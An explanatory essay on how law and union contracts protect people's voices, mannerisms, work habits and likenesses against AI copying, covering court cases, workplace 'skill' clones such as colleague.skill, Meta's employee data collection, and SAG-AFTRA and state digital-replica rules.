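Leo Pellegrino's case shows how little legal protection a dancer may have over a signature move. Pellegrino, who dances while playing the saxophone, said he could perform his best-known move only because his feet rotate outwards unusually far. Justia's *Choreographer Settles Copyright Lawsuit Concerning Fortnite Dance Emote* (2024) lists his suit among the earlier ones over *Fortnite* emotes. In 2020 a federal judge in Pennsylvania rejected his right of publicity claim because the characters who performed the move did not look like him and spent their time fighting instead of giving concerts. The judge let him continue only with a claim that players might think he endorsed the game.

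In the same year a federal judge in Maryland dismissed a suit against Epic by Jaylen Brantley and Jared Nickens, two former college basketball players who had helped to popularise the "Running Man" dance. They argued that Epic's emote of the dance used their identities. The judge found that their complaint was about a copied dance, and that federal copyright law displaced their state claims. Suno makes a similar argument against Jason Isbell and the other musicians. The argument is especially hard on dancers, because copyright law may displace their claims even when the dance is too simple for copyright to protect.

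### Recognising someone without a face

The oldest leading case about manner is *Chaplin v. Amador* (1928). Charles Amador had made a film as "Charlie Aplin", wearing the moustache, bowler hat and baggy trousers of Charlie Chaplin's Tramp and copying his manner. A California appeals court upheld an order against using the name or imitating the Tramp in a way likely to deceive the public. It said that Chaplin's case was "based upon fraud and deception" and did not depend on any exclusive right to the role, clothes or mannerisms. A comedian who copied the Tramp's walk under his own name would therefore have been much safer legally.

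Guy Lombardo led the band on American New Year's Eve broadcasts for decades. An advertising agency working for Volkswagen negotiated with him about a commercial, failed to reach a deal, and hired an actor to imitate his gestures while conducting a band in party hats playing "Auld Lang Syne". In *Lombardo v. Doyle, Dane & Bernbach* (1977), a New York appeals court rejected his claim under the state's Civil Rights Law, which then covered only a person's name, portrait or picture. But the judges allowed a common-law claim that rested on more than deception, because he had spent forty years building a public personality with commercial value.

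New York's highest court undercut that second holding in 1984, when it ruled that the Civil Rights Law was the only source of such rights in the state. That is why Judge Oetken dismissed the Lovo actors' other claims about their identities. The legislature later added "voice" to the law but not gesture. A bandleader with the same complaint today would have to persuade a court that the actor's imitation was the bandleader's "portrait or picture".

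The Ninth Circuit, applying California law, reached the opposite result in *White v. Samsung* (1992). Samsung had run an advertisement showing a robot in a wig and gown, posed like Vanna White beside a *Wheel of Fortune* board. The court held that the robot was not her "likeness" under the state's statute, but let her common-law claim proceed. The majority reasoned that if the law listed forbidden ways of using someone's identity, advertisers would invent new ones. Judge Arthur Alarcón, dissenting in part, thought the robot portrayed a role that other women could fill. He had a point, because without the game board few viewers would have recognized a blonde robot in an evening gown as White.

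Judge Alex Kozinski objected in 1993, when the full court declined to reconsider the case, that White had gained something stronger than copyright. Copyright allows fair use, leaves room for parody and does not protect ideas, but the right the majority gave White had none of these limits. He also worried that White could block a parody of *Wheel of Fortune* even if the show's owners had licensed it. "Overprotecting intellectual property is as harmful as underprotecting it," he wrote. A jury later awarded White $403,000.

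Kozinski's worry applies more strongly to mannerisms than to faces. A new comedian can avoid using another comedian's face, but may not know whose pause or shrug he has picked up. A right without an idea-expression distinction could make him liable for something he learned by watching television.

Two 2013 decisions about college football video games dealt more directly with free speech. Electronic Arts (EA) left players' names out of its *NCAA Football* series but gave its characters their real shirt numbers, heights, weights, skin tones and home states. It also sent questionnaires to team equipment managers so it could match players' distinctive behaviour on the field. Ryan Hart, a former Rutgers quarterback, sued in New Jersey, and Sam Keller, who had played for Arizona State and Nebraska, sued in California.

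EA argued that the First Amendment protected its games. Both appeals courts asked whether EA had transformed the athletes into something new. Each decided by two votes to one that it had not, because the game showed college quarterbacks doing what had made them known, playing college football. The dissenting judges would have considered the game as a whole, including users' freedom to alter the players. EA and other defendants later agreed to pay the athletes a combined $60 million.

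Keller's character shared his build and facial features as well as his playing style, so we can't tell from the ruling whether playing style alone would have been enough. Pellegrino's case suggests it would not, at least where the character looks different and is doing something else. A game that gave an invented quarterback only Keller's habits would fall between the two cases, because the character would still be playing football.

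### How well movement identifies people

Viewers can sometimes recognise a person from movement alone. In 1977 the psychologists James Cutting and Lynn Kozlowski recorded six friends walking, with only points of light on their joints visible. When the friends later watched the recordings, they named the walker correctly 38% of the time, compared with 17% expected from guessing. In a similar experiment in 2005, Fani Loula and colleagues found that people recognised their own movements best and their friends' movements next, but did no better than chance with strangers. Friends had the same advantage in judging voice clones.

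Computers do much better. Emily Carlson and colleagues (2020) recorded 73 people dancing to eight genres of music and trained a program on the recordings. It identified the dancer 94% of the time but the genre less than 30% of the time. Each person's way of moving apparently varied less from song to song than the music did.

The largest study, by Vivek Nair and colleagues (2023), used recordings of 55,541 people playing *Beat Saber*, a virtual reality game in which players slice flying blocks to music. The recordings contain the position and rotation of each player's headset and two hand controllers, but no image of the player. After training on five minutes of movement per player, a program picked the right person out of all 55,541 with 94% accuracy from 100 seconds of new movement, and 73% from ten seconds.

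Part of that success must come from the body. The headset's height shows how tall a player is and the controllers show reach, so the figures overstate how well manner alone identifies a person. The players were also all doing the same task. Still, the signal is hard to remove. In 2024 Nair, Mark Roman Miller and colleagues added noise to such recordings, lowered the frame rate and precision, and discarded some of the measurements, and identification remained nearly perfect each time.

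These programs could help a performer prove that someone used recordings of her, though they have the same weakness as the voice-recognition scores in David Greene's case. A developer could also use one to adjust an animated figure until the program no longer matched it to anyone.

But identity law generally depends on what people recognise, and an ordinary viewer cannot pick one person out of 55,541 from three moving points. The Illinois biometric law that the musicians suing Suno rely on lists voiceprints and scans of the hand or face, but not gait, so it probably would not cover a company that analysed how a dancer walks.

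### Briony Monroe and Tilly Norwood

The London studio Particle6 presented Tilly Norwood, a computer-generated character, as an actress at a film conference in Zurich in September 2025. SAG-AFTRA, the US performers' union, condemned the idea of replacing actors with "synthetics". Briony Monroe, a Scottish actor, told the reporter Jane Bradley that one promotional picture strikingly resembled her and that a scene in Norwood's showreel copied her mannerisms.

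Xicoia, the Particle6 talent studio that created Norwood, replied that it had designed the character from scratch without using Monroe's "likeness, image, voice, or personal data". Particle6 calls the resemblance a coincidence in STV News' *'I believe my face was used to create an AI actress'*. The performers' union Equity has taken legal advice on Monroe's behalf, but no court has considered her claim.

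The public evidence for it is thin. Monroe herself says that the other pictures don't look like her and that the character changes from clip to clip. Some people online agreed about the resemblance but also saw a resemblance to the actor Florence Pugh. Gestures are weaker evidence than a face because actors learn many of the same ones. A studio can also generate many scenes, and some may happen to remind somebody of a particular performer.

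The studio's denial has limits too, because Particle6 can say what its own staff put into the tools they used to build Norwood, but not whether the tools' developers trained them on films in which Monroe appears. Its founder, Eline van der Velden, said in July 2026 that her team had used publicly available tools and knew little about the material behind them. She added that people would have to accept that the technology had been "trained on all of us", according to BNN Bloomberg's *Creator defends AI ‘actor’ Tilly Norwood after feature film backlash* (2026).

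So Monroe's footage may have contributed to Norwood without anyone setting out to copy her. Whoopi Goldberg complained that the character came from "5,000 other actors", with Bette Davis's attitude and Humphrey Bogart's lips. If thousands of performers each contributed a little, the cases about manner don't help any of them much. Nobody mistakes Norwood for a particular actor, as audiences might have mistaken Aplin for Chaplin, and the character doesn't bring one person to mind, as Samsung's robot did. Actors could still lose work to such characters, but the loss would fall on the profession as a whole.

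Equity wants Parliament to go further than the courts have. In an open letter published in November 2026 and reproduced in Megaphone UK's *Protect Performers*, it asks for rights over "voice, mannerisms, movements and likeness" that anyone could use to stop malicious digital replicas. Bryant's *Cate Blanchett, Kate Winslet Urge UK Government to Combat AI Deepfakes* (2026) reports more than 6,000 signatories. *Actors Act Against AI* notes that Guernsey, a British dependency, already offers image rights that cover mannerisms. The government says it will open a consultation on digital replicas before the end of the year, according to Inquisitr's *Ian McKellen and Kate Winslet sign letter seeking AI replica rights* (2026).

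Even the right that Equity wants might not help Monroe, because she would have to show that Norwood is a replica of her. A broader right, covering each mannerism separately, would help her more but would also apply to human performers, who learn by copying one another. Ribeiro has said he based the Carlton dance on Courteney Cox's dancing in a Bruce Springsteen video and on an Eddie Murphy comedy routine.

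## What happens when AI copies how someone thinks and works?

Office workers also learn by copying one another. A junior programmer picks up what her manager looks for when he checks code, usually without either of them writing it down. In March 2026 Zhou Tianyi, a 24-year-old engineer at the Shanghai Artificial Intelligence Laboratory, published colleague.skill, a program that puts this kind of knowledge in writing. A user supplies a departing colleague's chats, emails and documents, and the program turns them into instructions for an AI agent, which is software that can carry out tasks as well as answer questions.

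The program began as a spoof. According to Jiang's *Colleague Skill*, Zhou called it a whim that took under four hours and promised to "turn cold goodbyes into warm skills". City News Service's *The Employee Quit But Her AI Clone Didn't* (2026) describes preset personalities such as "ByteDance style" and "old-school state enterprise", and says the program also copied a colleague's tactics for avoiding blame. Within five days, more than 10,000 people had bookmarked it on GitHub, a site where programmers share code. Many young Chinese workers were already worried about losing their jobs to AI, and some of them didn't find the spoof funny.

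### From chat logs to a file of instructions

By May, Zhou was presenting the idea as research. In *COLLEAGUE.SKILL*, Zhou, Liu and colleagues (2026) explain that the program accepts exports from Slack, WeChat and Chinese office apps, along with email archives, PDFs and screenshots. A language model searches this material for evidence of how the person works, including their procedures, standards and rules of thumb, and how they deal with people, such as their usual expressions and the point at which they push back.

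The result is a folder of ordinary text files. The file work.md describes the person's working methods, persona.md describes their manner, and SKILL.md combines the two. An agent normally sees only the skill's name and a short description, and loads the full instructions when a task calls for them. If the skill describes a careful engineer, an agent reviewing new code would check authentication, input validation and exposure of sensitive data before commenting on anything minor.

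colleague.skill doesn't change the agent's underlying model, although people call the process "distillation", an engineering term for training a small model to copy a large one. The file works much like writing samples that a user can paste into a request, except that it contains a model's summary of the person, sometimes alongside their own words. A manager can open the file, read its description of someone and delete a line.

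Users can also correct it. If someone types "he would not say that", the program records the situation, the mistake and the right behaviour, then rewrites the file and keeps the old version. But the person making the correction is usually a colleague or manager, not the person described. Zhou and colleagues warn that corrections may add the editor's bias and make disputed evidence look settled. An engineer who has left the company might never learn that the file describes her as timid.

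Zhou and colleagues didn't test whether a skill faithfully reproduces a person or improves anyone's work, and they don't claim that it does either. Their caution is sensible because the "digital twins" in Tianyi Peng's studies were poor at predicting how people differ from one another.

### Stand-ins in the office

In the best-known real case, a games and media company in Shandong province built an AI system from the chat logs, documents and working habits of a human resources employee who had left. Hou (2026), in *AI clones spark debate on workplace ethics*, reports that the system introduces itself as the former employee's digital avatar, answers routine questions, organises spreadsheets and sends calendar invitations. A colleague called it "a bit dumb". The employee had agreed to it and apparently found it "kind of fun".

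Few of these tasks require imitating anyone, since an ordinary office assistant program can send invitations. The old records probably helped mainly by providing local knowledge, such as who approves which form.

A former video editor, called Li Yao (a pseudonym) in Luo, Tang and Han's *Cover Story*, had a worse experience. Nearly a year after she resigned, former colleagues told her they could still hear her voice in the company's new advertisements. She had worked on voice-overs there, and the company had cloned her voice. She now spends her evenings scrolling through short videos, taking screenshots and reporting the advertisements to platforms. When a platform deletes one, a new version soon replaces it.

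Some employers ask current staff to document themselves. Hou reports that certain companies routinely require staff to submit skills. An intern at a Chinese technology company, whom Luo and colleagues call Xu Kejia, thought she had been hired to write animation scripts, but her real task was to teach an AI system to write them with a human feel. Writing the scripts herself was often quicker.

It is hard to say how common this is. Xinhua's *China Focus* (2026) cites a survey in which 59.7% of Chinese companies had used "digital employees" to some degree, and 13.4% had added them to their formal headcount and set targets for them. A digital employee can be any software that fills a role, so the survey doesn't show how many copy a particular person.

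#### Handing over a blank version

Within a week of colleague.skill becoming famous, Deng Xiaoxian, an AI product manager with a law degree, published a reply called anti-distillation.skill. Employees run a document through the tool before submitting it for AI training. The tool removes the useful knowledge but keeps the professional tone, and saves the full version privately for the employee.

*China Daily*, the newspaper Hou writes for, tried it on advice about feature writing. The original told writers to open with a character in a specific scene and let dialogue or a decision reveal the theme. The treated version said that openings can vary with the effect the writer wants.

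The tool drew more than four million views in four days. Another developer made keep-a-hand.skill, which helps workers give up standard procedures while holding back their judgement and creativity.

Neither tool is a safe way to resist. An employee who hands over deliberately useless documents may be breaking her contract, and the private copy could contain her employer's confidential information. The tools also harm colleagues, who will follow the useless advice if nobody warns them.

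#### Keystrokes at Meta

Meta collected work habits differently. In April 2026 it told US employees that it would record their mouse movements, clicks and keystrokes, and occasionally take pictures of their screens, to train AI agents under a programme called the Model Capability Initiative. When an employee asked about opting out, the chief technology officer, Andrew Bosworth, answered that there was "no opt out on your work provided laptop", according to Platformer's *The week that Meta employees became training data*. The same week, Meta confirmed that it would lay off about 8,000 people.

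More than 1,800 employees signed a petition against the programme. They worried that it would capture passwords and immigration documents, and some feared that they were training their replacements. In June Meta let them pause the recording for up to 30 minutes at a time. Then an engineer discovered that people across the company could see the collected data, including private conversations. Meta suspended the programme on 22 June, according to Washenko (2026) in *Meta is 'pausing' employee tracking program*. Business Standard's *Meta tried to turn employee activity into AI data* (2026) reports that it was still suspended in September, and that Meta said participation would be optional if it returned. Meta has not said whether it used the data to train any model.

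Meta wanted its agents to learn things that nearly everyone does, like choosing from a dropdown menu, rather than to copy any individual. No single employee could recognise herself in the finished agent, much as no single actor can claim Tilly Norwood. Employees objected to the surveillance, the lack of choice and the threat to their jobs, and those objections would stand even if the agent resembled nobody.

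### Who owns what an employee knows

Firms have long kept some of what their employees learn. Departing staff write handover notes, and a nurse's observation about falls may become the rule for a whole ward without anyone thinking the hospital has stolen from her. An engineer at a Seattle cloud company told Luo and colleagues that his or her team had put its security lessons into AI skills, which now make the first checks on new code. The engineer described this as "encapsulating the collective experience formed by the team" rather than distilling one person.

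The employer often has a share in that experience. It paid for the hours, supplied the problems and sometimes taught the employee how to solve them. A written record of what she knew also saves the colleagues who stay from having to work it out again. Copying her methods doesn't take them away from her, so she can still use them in her next job.

She may still lose something, because her skill is worth more when few others can supply it. A paper checklist needed an experienced engineer to apply it, but an agent can apply one itself, at any hour and in several offices at once. Wang Tianyu, a labour law scholar at the Chinese Academy of Social Sciences, says that each copy adds to the company's data assets while "potentially weakening the worker's future employability".

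Zhang Linghan, a law professor in Beijing, distinguishes work data, which a company may own, from the broader abilities that someone builds over years. The distinction is reasonable but hard to apply. Suppose an engineer tells her team in a chat message never to release software on a Friday. The message is in the company's records, but the judgement behind it may come from two decades with four employers. Qian and Yu (2026), in *When workers become ‘skills’*, point to the same difficulty in separating what an organisation taught someone from what that person developed alone.

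#### The "rights mirage"

In *The Law of Employee Distillation and Cloning*, the legal scholar Yang Chen argues that employees seem to have many legal protections against copying but have little control in practice. He calls this a "rights mirage". The table lists his objection to each area of law and what a worker might still get from it.

| Area of law | Chen's objection | What a worker might still get |
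|---|---|---|
| Privacy | It covers only narrow kinds of intrusive collection | A complaint if the employer captures passwords or private messages |
| Data protection | It is fragmented and uneven | Substantial limits on collection in Europe; in California, a right to see and delete some data held by larger companies |
| Copyright | It often favours the employer | Rights in work done outside the job, since US law usually treats the employer as the author of the rest |
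| Trade secrets | They often favour the employer | Freedom to use general skill and experience elsewhere, but no power to stop the old firm keeping a copy |
| Right of publicity | It rarely reaches an ordinary working identity | A claim if the firm trades on a name, face or recognisable voice |
| Contract | It turns unequal bargaining power into formal consent | Any limits that the worker or a union managed to negotiate |

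Li Yao's claim is about as strong as an employee's could be, because her colleagues recognise the voice, the company used it in advertisements, and she did not agree. In April 2024 the Beijing Internet Court accepted a similar claim, awarding 250,000 yuan to a voice-over artist after a company that owned her recordings let a software firm use them to make an AI voice. The judges held that owning the recordings did not entitle the company to license a clone of her voice.

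So Li does have a right, but it is hard to enforce. Yu Zehui, a Beijing lawyer, told Luo and colleagues that the few people who win such cases are usually celebrities, and that their compensation is often far less than their legal costs. Li also has to find each advertisement herself.

An employee whose voice wasn't copied would have to base her case on the use of her records. You Yunting, a Shanghai lawyer, says that a company may claim an employee's work products but may not train AI on personal chat logs, emails or behavioural data without consent, according to Caixin Global's *Chinese Firm Uses Employee Data to Build AI Worker* (2026). Another lawyer, Fu Jian, warned that training on such data without consent could bring a prison sentence of up to seven years. An employer might reply that the law lets it process data necessary for managing staff, but lawyers disagree over whether that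 could cover cloning someone who has left. The employee would also need evidence from internal systems that she can no longer open.

Even if she won, the company could rebuild the stand-in from its manuals and design documents. It could also delete persona.md, which would remove her name, tone of voice and private messages and leave only the order in which a good engineer looks for faults. The claims in the table would be of little use against the remaining file, which contains most of what the employer wanted. Xiao Bo, an AI product manager, told Hou that companies treat personal quirks as waste to remove from a work system. Chen's argument is most convincing here, because the law most firmly protects the parts of an employee that her employer needs least.

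Wang thinks China's Civil Code might also cover a linguistic style that the public would recognise as one person's, but few people outside an accountant's office would recognise her writing.

Workers in Europe are better protected. According to Platformer, Meta's recording programme doesn't run there because of privacy law and worker protections. These rules applied before the company collected anything, so European employees didn't have to discover a clone, prove where it came from or sue. Workers will seldom be able to prove what went into a model, so limits on collection probably protect them better than rights over the result.

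Chen would allow employee cloning, but with notice, meaningful consent or bargaining, limits on use, compensation and collective governance. He proposes these partly because he thinks uncontrolled copying also harms employers, since people who expect their notes to be used to replace them will share less and invest less in their own skills. Deng's tool is an early sign that Chen is right about people sharing less, though we can't tell from four million views how many people used it.

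Compensation is the hardest part to design. Wang suggests a "data dividend" that would give workers a share of the value their skills create. But if forty people's messages went into one checklist, nobody could say with confidence how much each message contributed. A fee for a fixed period of use, agreed when an employee hands over her records, would be cruder but much easier to pay. Many companies haven't settled even the simpler question of who owns what staff make with AI. In the figures Xinhua cites, 51.3% had vague rules or none, and 24% had clear rules for sharing ownership with employees.

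### Advice in an expert's name

An expert with a public reputation has more legal protection than an office worker, provided that someone uses her name. In August 2025 the writing-software company Grammarly launched Expert Review, which it later withdrew after experts protested. Subscribers paying about $12 a month received comments "inspired by" well-known people, including Stephen King, the astrophysicist Neil deGrasse Tyson and the investigative journalist Julia Angwin. The screen displayed the words "applying ideas from Julia Angwin" next to a short biography of her.

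Angwin says she learned about it from another journalist's article in March 2026. On 11 March she sued Grammarly's owner, Superhuman, on behalf of hundreds of people whose names the company had used. Law360's *Angwin v. Superhuman Platform, Inc* (2026) lists the case before Judge John Koeltl in federal court in Manhattan. Her main claims, according to the legal information site FindLaw, are under the publicity laws of New York and California. She also claims unjust enrichment, which looks vulnerable because Judge Oetken dismissed a similar claim by the Lovo actors.

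The publicity claim is simpler than the musicians' case against Suno, because Grammarly itself chose Angwin's name and displayed it in a paid product. Grammarly's best defence is probably that "inspired by" told readers she had not taken part, but Angwin alleges that the design led users to think she had. She also worried that a user who followed "her" advice and got a bad grade would blame her.

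Grammarly used Angwin's authority but copied little of her judgement, at least in the comments FindLaw gives as examples. These include "Sharpen the opening" and "Lead with personal stake", which almost any editor might write. If the company had attributed the same advice to "an investigative journalist", Angwin would have lost most of her claim, even though her years of published work would still have helped to train the system, if her allegation about training is true.

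The psychologist Martin Seligman, known for his work on happiness and optimism, had nearly the opposite experience. Politico reported in 2023 that a team in Beijing and Wuhan, led by his former student Yukun Zhao, had built a chatbot nicknamed "Ask Martin" from his writings without asking him. It drew on his ideas and answered in a folksier version of his prose. It copied his thinking much more thoroughly than Expert Review copied Angwin's. Seligman, who was about 80 and had been considering his legacy, was impressed. He shared the chatbot with family and friends and decided to accept it.

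Seligman was pleased, while Angwin was, in her words, "shocked and horrified". The difference could be that Seligman knew Zhao, heard about the bot from him and found his ideas represented fairly well, whereas Grammarly was a company selling subscriptions. But Seligman's pleasure doesn't show that Zhao was right to build the bot without asking. Another psychologist might have refused, but would have found out only after the bot was built.

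An expert who approves of a copy still can't supervise it. Someone in distress might take what "Ask Martin" says for Seligman's considered view and act on it. Qian and Yu describe this as a gap in responsibility. People assume an answer reflects the expert's judgement, but the expert typically has little power to correct it, and the developer, the company and the user can each blame the others.

The problem is worse when the expert has died. Zhang Xuefeng was a famous Chinese adviser on university admissions. Shortly after his death in 2026, a project called Zhang Xuefeng.skill appeared on GitHub. It was built from his books, interviews and other public material to answer questions in his manner. A family that trusts the copy because they trusted him could choose a degree based on advice he would have changed had he lived.

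### Partners, parents and research subjects

People soon made versions of Colleague.skill for private life. One, ex-skill, uses the WeChat history of a former relationship to build a chatbot that writes like the former partner, including the cold one-word replies. One user joked about uploading 20 gigabytes of screenshots and spending $300, only for the chatbot to reply that she had never loved him. Another version imitates an academic supervisor's terse feedback.

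A Peking University student whom Hou calls Colin built an AI copy of his father, who had died suddenly of a heart attack in 2021. He used the messages and voice recordings his father had left. When Colin told the copy that he had got into his dream university, it replied, "I always knew you could do it." Colin wept, and he says the tool helped him and his mother through their grief. His father may well have believed those words, but he never said them about Colin's admission, and nobody can ask him whether he would have wanted a program to say them for him.

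Zhou and colleagues list copying former partners and relatives among the uses of their system. They warn of overattachment, simulation without consent and misuse of private chats, and recommend that people keep such skills on their own devices and be able to delete them. These measures protect well against hackers and companies but do little for the person copied, because whoever made the copy controls it. A woman whose former boyfriend clones her, for example, can't delete the clone.

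Data protection law may not help her either. Both the European rules and China's Personal Information Protection Law exempt individuals who handle data for purely personal or family purposes. An employer who clones an employee therefore faces obligations that a former partner, who has far more intimate messages, may avoid. That changes if he publishes the clone or uses it to harass her, and other laws can then apply.

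Someone who clones only himself still uses other people's words. The archive that Wellyanto and colleagues used included messages from the lead author's friends. A friend might recognise a story she told him in confidence if the clone repeated it to someone else, even with the names removed.

#### Clones in research

Joon Sung Park's team interviewed the people whose survey answers their models predicted, so those people knew they were taking part in research. The team also restricted access to the individual models. Other researchers could build similar models from years of public posts without contacting the people who wrote them. In the United States, federal rules generally require ethical review when researchers interact with people or use identifiable private information. Public posts often fall outside these rules, so a model imitating a named stranger might never be reviewed.

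The usual reason for exempting public posts is that reading them reveals nothing new. A clone is different because it answers questions its subject has never answered. A researcher could ask it how its subject would vote, whether she would report a colleague, or how low a salary she would accept. She could decline to answer if asked in person. The clone's answers might be wrong, but a wrong answer attached to her name can also hurt her.

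Reid McIlroy-Young and colleagues had earlier built chess programs that play like particular individuals. Their paper *Mimetic Models* (2022) distinguishes the person a model imitates, whoever runs the model and whoever interacts with it. They point out that someone could use such a model to prepare for dealing with the real person. An employer might rehearse a pay negotiation against a model of a job applicant. The applicant would be at a disadvantage even though nobody had impersonated her or published anything in her name.

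#### How people react to the idea

In a study published in 2023, Patrick Yung Kang Lee and colleagues asked 20 people of varied ages and backgrounds about eight imagined scenarios involving "AI clones". Participants feared that someone could use a clone to abuse or displace them, which the researchers called "doppelganger-phobia". Some felt that a clone would threaten their sense of being one unique person. Participants also worried that a clone of somebody they knew would misrepresent that person, or that they would grow too attached to it.

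These were reactions to stories, and people often misjudge how they will feel about things they haven't experienced. The few real cases are more mixed. Seligman liked his copy, and the Shandong employee was reportedly amused. Both learned of theirs from people they knew, and the Shandong employee agreed to it in advance. Angwin found hers through a news article, and Li Yao heard about hers from former colleagues after it was already working. Four cases are too few to separate the effect of being asked from the effects of money, reputation or the quality of the copy. A better test would be to build clones of volunteers, let other people use them for a month, and then interview the volunteers again.

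## What do digital-replica contracts and laws cover?

Screen actors in the United States, unlike Li Yao and Julia Angwin, can expect a company to ask before it copies them. Their union, SAG-AFTRA, went on strike for almost four months in 2023, partly over AI, and won rules on digital replicas. These are realistic computer-made versions of an identifiable person's voice or appearance. Members approved a successor contract in 2026 with 91.4% in favour (Screen Daily, 2026). Video-game performers struck for nearly a year to get their own agreement, which 95% of voters approved in July 2025 (Frankfurt Kurnit, *New SAG-AFTRA 2025 Interactive Media Agreement Approved by Members*, 2025).

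### How a replica clause works

A digital-replica clause first has to define what counts as a replica. The film and television contract sorts replicas by origin. An employment-based replica comes from an actor's work on a particular production, usually through a scan on set. An independently created replica exists apart from the production, such as one that an actor commissions herself and licenses to studios. Producers can now also build a replica from the film's footage, and the 2026 contract counts it as employment-based even if nobody scanned the actor, according to the Association of Talent Agents' *ATA Excerpted Summary 2026 TV/Theatrical Tentative Agreement* (2026).

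A character like Tilly Norwood, who isn't recognisable as any particular actor, is a "synthetic" and is covered by separate rules. Producers agree that they don't intend to use one in a human role unless it brings "significant additional value" compared with a digital replica. They must notify the union and bargain before using one. If they break these promises, the union can seek more in damages than a human actor would have earned.

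The video-game agreement is narrower. A vocal replica must come mainly from the performer's own work under the agreement, and the new speech must be "objectively identifiable" as the performer's. A visual replica counts only in scripted cinematic scenes. Another category covers replicas made from outside material, such as a podcast interview, or by typing the performer's name into a generative system. Davis+Gilbert's *SAG-AFTRA's New Video Game Agreement* (2025) adds that this category covers only people who have worked under a SAG-AFTRA contract in the past three years, which would seem to leave out an actor who retired five years ago. The law firm also warns that "objectively identifiable" is not clearly defined.

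These definitions give little protection to performers whom players recognise by their movement. In its bargaining chart, *Comparison of Union and Employer Proposals as of May 2, 2025* (2025), SAG-AFTRA complained that the employers' wording for replicas made from outside material covered only voice and literal appearance. Under that wording, someone recognisable by her facial acting or way of moving would have had no protection. The final agreement's limit to scripted scenes also appears to leave out how a character walks or fights during play.

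#### Consent and pay

Suppose an actress voices a smuggler in a game, and the studio wants AI to generate more of the smuggler's lines. The studio must ask her in clear writing, with a separate signature, and give a "reasonably specific description" of the intended use. Slator's *Voice Actors to Vote on New Video Game Agreement* (2025) lists other details the studio must disclose, including the size of the role, whether she would be reprising an earlier one, and whether the content is sexual or violent or involves slurs. The studio must also tell her whether the replica will talk to players live, which is called real-time generation in the agreement.

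A studio generally can't obtain a performer's consent for its other games when it first hires her, which is when she would find it hardest to refuse. However, it may ask at that point for consent covering a whole franchise if it describes the intended use and agrees on pay for each game. In May 2025, the two sides still hadn't agreed on how to define a franchise.

According to SAG-AFTRA's *FAQs on AI*, film producers must give actors at least 48 hours' notice of a scan, or notice at hiring if that is later, and ask for consent again for each new project. They don't need fresh consent for digital alterations that keep to what was "scripted, performed and/or recorded". The 2026 contract counts only a script that the actor received by the last day she performed the scene, so a producer can't write new lines afterwards and call them an alteration. The 2023 contract let producers clone an actor's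 voice to dub a film into another language without the actor's consent, but they will need consent for films that begin shooting from July 2027.

In games, a performer earns a session fee for every 300 lines generated with her replica, at about ten words a line. If the studio generates 9,000 words for the smuggler, the actress earns three session fees without recording anything. A live conversation has no fixed number of lines, so its minimum is 7.5 times the standard rate, according to GamesBeat's *SAG-AFTRA board approves agreement with game companies on AI and new contract* (2025). She can't count the lines herself, so within 90 days of release the studio must report which characters used a replica and how it calculated the pay, according to Frankfurt Kurnit's *Inside the New SAG-AFTRA Interactive Media Agreement*.

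The video game contract sets no minimum price for replicas made from outside material, except for live use. Davis+Gilbert expects the potential savings to attract more producers. The film contract had a similar gap until 2026, when it set the day performer's rate as a minimum and required residuals, the payments actors receive when a production is reused.

#### Withdrawal and death

An actress usually can't withdraw her consent just because she changes her mind. Her consent stops applying if the studio goes beyond the description she signed, and she can suspend it during a strike. But Slator reports that once a studio has built her replica into a game for live conversation, she can't revoke her consent even during a strike. The 2026 film contract is stricter and forbids producers to use a replica during a strike if the use requires consent and the actor could refuse to work.

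Consent continues after death unless the performer limited it. If the performer never consented, the employer must ask their estate or another authorised representative, or the union if nobody can find one. Some members asked why consent shouldn't expire at death. The union answered that the law gives dead performers little protection in films, so the contract adds some. The contract does add protection when an employer has to ask a family for permission for the first time, but it doesn't help a family that wants to end a permission the performer gave decades earlier.

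### The AI Darth Vader in *Fortnite*

In May 2025 Epic Games added a Darth Vader to *Fortnite* that could talk with players in James Earl Jones's voice. Jones, who had died the previous September, had signed a deal letting the voice-cloning company Respeecher use his archived recordings, according to Carcasole's *SAG-AFTRA Files Unfair Labor Practice Charge Over AI Darth Vader In Fortnite*, and his estate supported the *Fortnite* version.

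SAG-AFTRA still objected, and on 19 May it filed a charge against Llama Productions, an Epic subsidiary that had signed the union's video-game contract. It filed the charge with the National Labor Relations Board (NLRB), the federal agency that handles disputes between unions and employers. US employers must generally bargain with a union before they change its members' working conditions. The charge (SAG-AFTRA, 2025) accused Llama of "utilizing AI-generated voices to replace bargaining unit work" without bargaining first. Proskauer's *SAG-AFTRA Strikes Back* (2025) describes the dispute as more about process than technology.

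In a public statement about *Fortnite*, SAG-AFTRA accepted that members and their estates may license replicas, but wanted to protect the work of human sound-alikes who had been "matching Darth Vader's iconic rhythm and tone" in games. These imitators had a grievance because an authorised copy of the man they imitated could take their jobs, whereas Bette Midler was the one with the grievance when Ula Hedwig imitated her for Ford. Replica clauses give sound-alikes little help, since the power to consent and the right to be paid belong to the person copied.

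The NLRB never ruled on the charge. On 16 July 2025 it approved the union's request to withdraw the charge, and the case is now closed (NLRB, *Llama Productions LLC*, 2025). Members had ratified the new video-game agreement a week earlier, and TRT World (2025) lists Llama among the companies the agreement covers. The union may have dropped the charge because it now had rules for such voices, but the public docket gives no reason. It is still undecided whether an employer must bargain before replacing a sound-alike with a licensed clone.

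### What the statutes count as a copy

Union contracts bind only the companies that sign them, but two California laws that took effect in January 2025 apply more widely. Both define a digital replica as a "computer-generated, highly realistic electronic representation" that people can readily identify as someone's voice or visual likeness. The replica must appear in a performance that the person did not give or that someone has fundamentally altered.

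The first, AB 2602, makes a replica clause unenforceable if it lets an employer use a replica in place of work the person would otherwise have done in person, it does not describe the intended uses in reasonable detail, and the person had neither a lawyer who negotiated the replica rights nor a union agreement that addresses replicas. All three conditions must hold, so an actor whose lawyer negotiated a vague clause may still be bound by it.

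The second law, AB 1836, applies for seventy years after a well-known person's death. Anyone who puts a replica of the person in a film or recording during that time without consent from whoever holds the rights owes at least $10,000. Exceptions include news, satire, criticism and biographical works.

New York has a contract rule much like California's AB 2602, but it covers only simulations so close that a layperson could not readily distinguish them from the real voice or likeness. A voice that people recognise but find slightly off, like the clones in Kuch and colleagues' experiment, would probably meet California's definition but might not meet New York's. For dead performers, New York's 2021 law mainly targeted replicas likely to deceive the public, and a clear disclaimer could be enough to comply. Legislators tightened the law in December 2025 to require consent from heirs.

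Tennessee's ELVIS Act of 2024 is broader than either. The law firm Fredrikson quotes the Act's definition of voice as sound that is "readily identifiable and attributable to a particular individual", whether it contains the actual voice "or a simulation of the voice". That wording doesn't require a computer, so it might cover a human mimic like Hedwig. The right lasts ten years after death, and longer if the estate keeps using it commercially.

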